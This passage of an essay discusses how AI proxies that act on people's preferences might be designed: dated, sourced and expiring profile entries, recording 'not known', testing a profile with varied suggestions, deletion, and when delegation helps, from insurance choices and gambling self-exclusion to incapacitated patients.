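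A proxy can still do a lot of useful political work. It could read the planning notices and tell Ruth that the council wants to close her library, or set out the best case against her view. She would cast the vote herself, after hearing something that might change her mind.

### Designing a profile that can be wrong

Much of the harm in these cases comes from recording a guess or an old remark as if it were an instruction. Several design changes would help, but none can supply a preference that nobody has discovered.

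Each entry should keep its date, its source and the person's own words where possible. Marchegiani's proposal for hospitals does this, and would have preserved Alice's doubts. Each entry should also show whether it is an inference or something the person said, so that the proxy never treats "she seems to like tall men" as something Ruth told it.

Entries should expire, and the proxy should then check with the user rather than simply delete them. Users shouldn't have to set every expiry date themselves, because people tend to expect less change in their lives than older people report. But checking burdens users. In the Australian survey, 1.8% of people who called themselves straight used another label four years later. If each question counts as one point of burden, asking 1,000 of these people every four years would add 1,000 points each time and find about 18 changes, if they all answered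 openly. That is worthwhile if each discovery saves at least 56 points, which it would for a filter on whom someone meets but not for a choice of yoghurt.

Software also needs a way to record "not known". A model may fill an empty field with the typical answer, and a dating app that requires a choice between "men" and "women" records a definite answer even from someone who is unsure. But "declined to say" can also be revealing. If only people with something to hide decline, anyone who sees the profile will learn to infer that the person is hiding something, so the record should look the same whether the person refused the question or never saw it.

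Varied suggestions are the most direct way to uncover the hidden evidence. Suppose Ruth agrees to see one person a week from outside her usual settings, and would respond to one in ten of them if her profile is wrong. In that case, she would have a 96% chance of responding at least once in 30 weeks. If she would respond to only one in 100, the chance falls to 26%, and a lack of responses would be weak evidence that her profile is right. The service should pick these people without using any guess about her, and let her stop at any time.

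If Ruth deletes a message about a friend, the proxy should also delete anything it inferred from that message. This is fairly easy when the profile is a list of entries with sources. It is much harder with a model trained on her messages, because training spreads the information through the model and, as Marchegiani notes, nobody can reliably trace an answer back to the remark that produced it. Deleting an old entry may also remove evidence the proxy could use to recognize that Ruth has changed, but she may want it gone for exactly that reason, and the decision should be hers.

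People may want different amounts of control. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train a prototype proxy for decisions about their future medical care. They mapped the features people asked for by how much freedom each gave the agent and how much control it left to humans. A single switch between "ask me" and "decide for me" would be too crude for most people. Ruth, for example, might happily let a proxy choose her dentist but not her wine.

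### The case for delegating more

People can lose a great deal by deciding for themselves. In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied employees of a large American firm who had to pick a health insurance plan. Some plans cost more than another available plan no matter how much care the employee needed. Most employees chose one of these, and overspent by an amount equal to about 24% of their premiums. A proxy could have avoided that without knowing anything about their tastes. It needs little information about a person when nearly everyone would agree on what counts as a mistake.

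Deciding whether to leave a choice to a proxy is harder when the choice looks bad only to other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe agents whose developers limit their attitude to risk, so that a reckless user doesn't get an equally reckless agent. Such limits seem reasonable when other people would share the losses, or when the user could lose her home. But if developers applied them more widely, cautious Kate and adventurous Nate would get the same dinner. Letting users choose how their agents are set up doesn't fully solve this, because participants in the gambling experiment were hardly better than chance at picking the agent that served them best.

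People sometimes delegate because they don't trust their later choices. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets people shut themselves out of licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. A proxy that kept asking a gambler whether he still wanted the block would defeat the block's purpose, since he will be most eager to say no when he most needs it. His attempts to bet are revealed preferences of a sort, but he has asked the proxy to ignore them. Blocking him differs from hiding women from Ruth because he knew what he was giving up when he chose the block, and because the block ends.

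The case for a proxy is strongest when people can't choose at all. Without a prediction, the decision for an unconscious patient with no family falls to a doctor who has never met her. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to decisions made in a patient's best interests, which could include people who have never been able to state a treatment preference. A proxy for such a patient can't defer to past instructions, but it can pay attention to how she responds now. Earp and colleagues also want carers to ask incapacitated patients about their present wishes, as far as they can express them. If a woman with advanced dementia relaxes whenever someone plays dance music, her proxy should play it, even if twenty years of records show that she used to switch it off.
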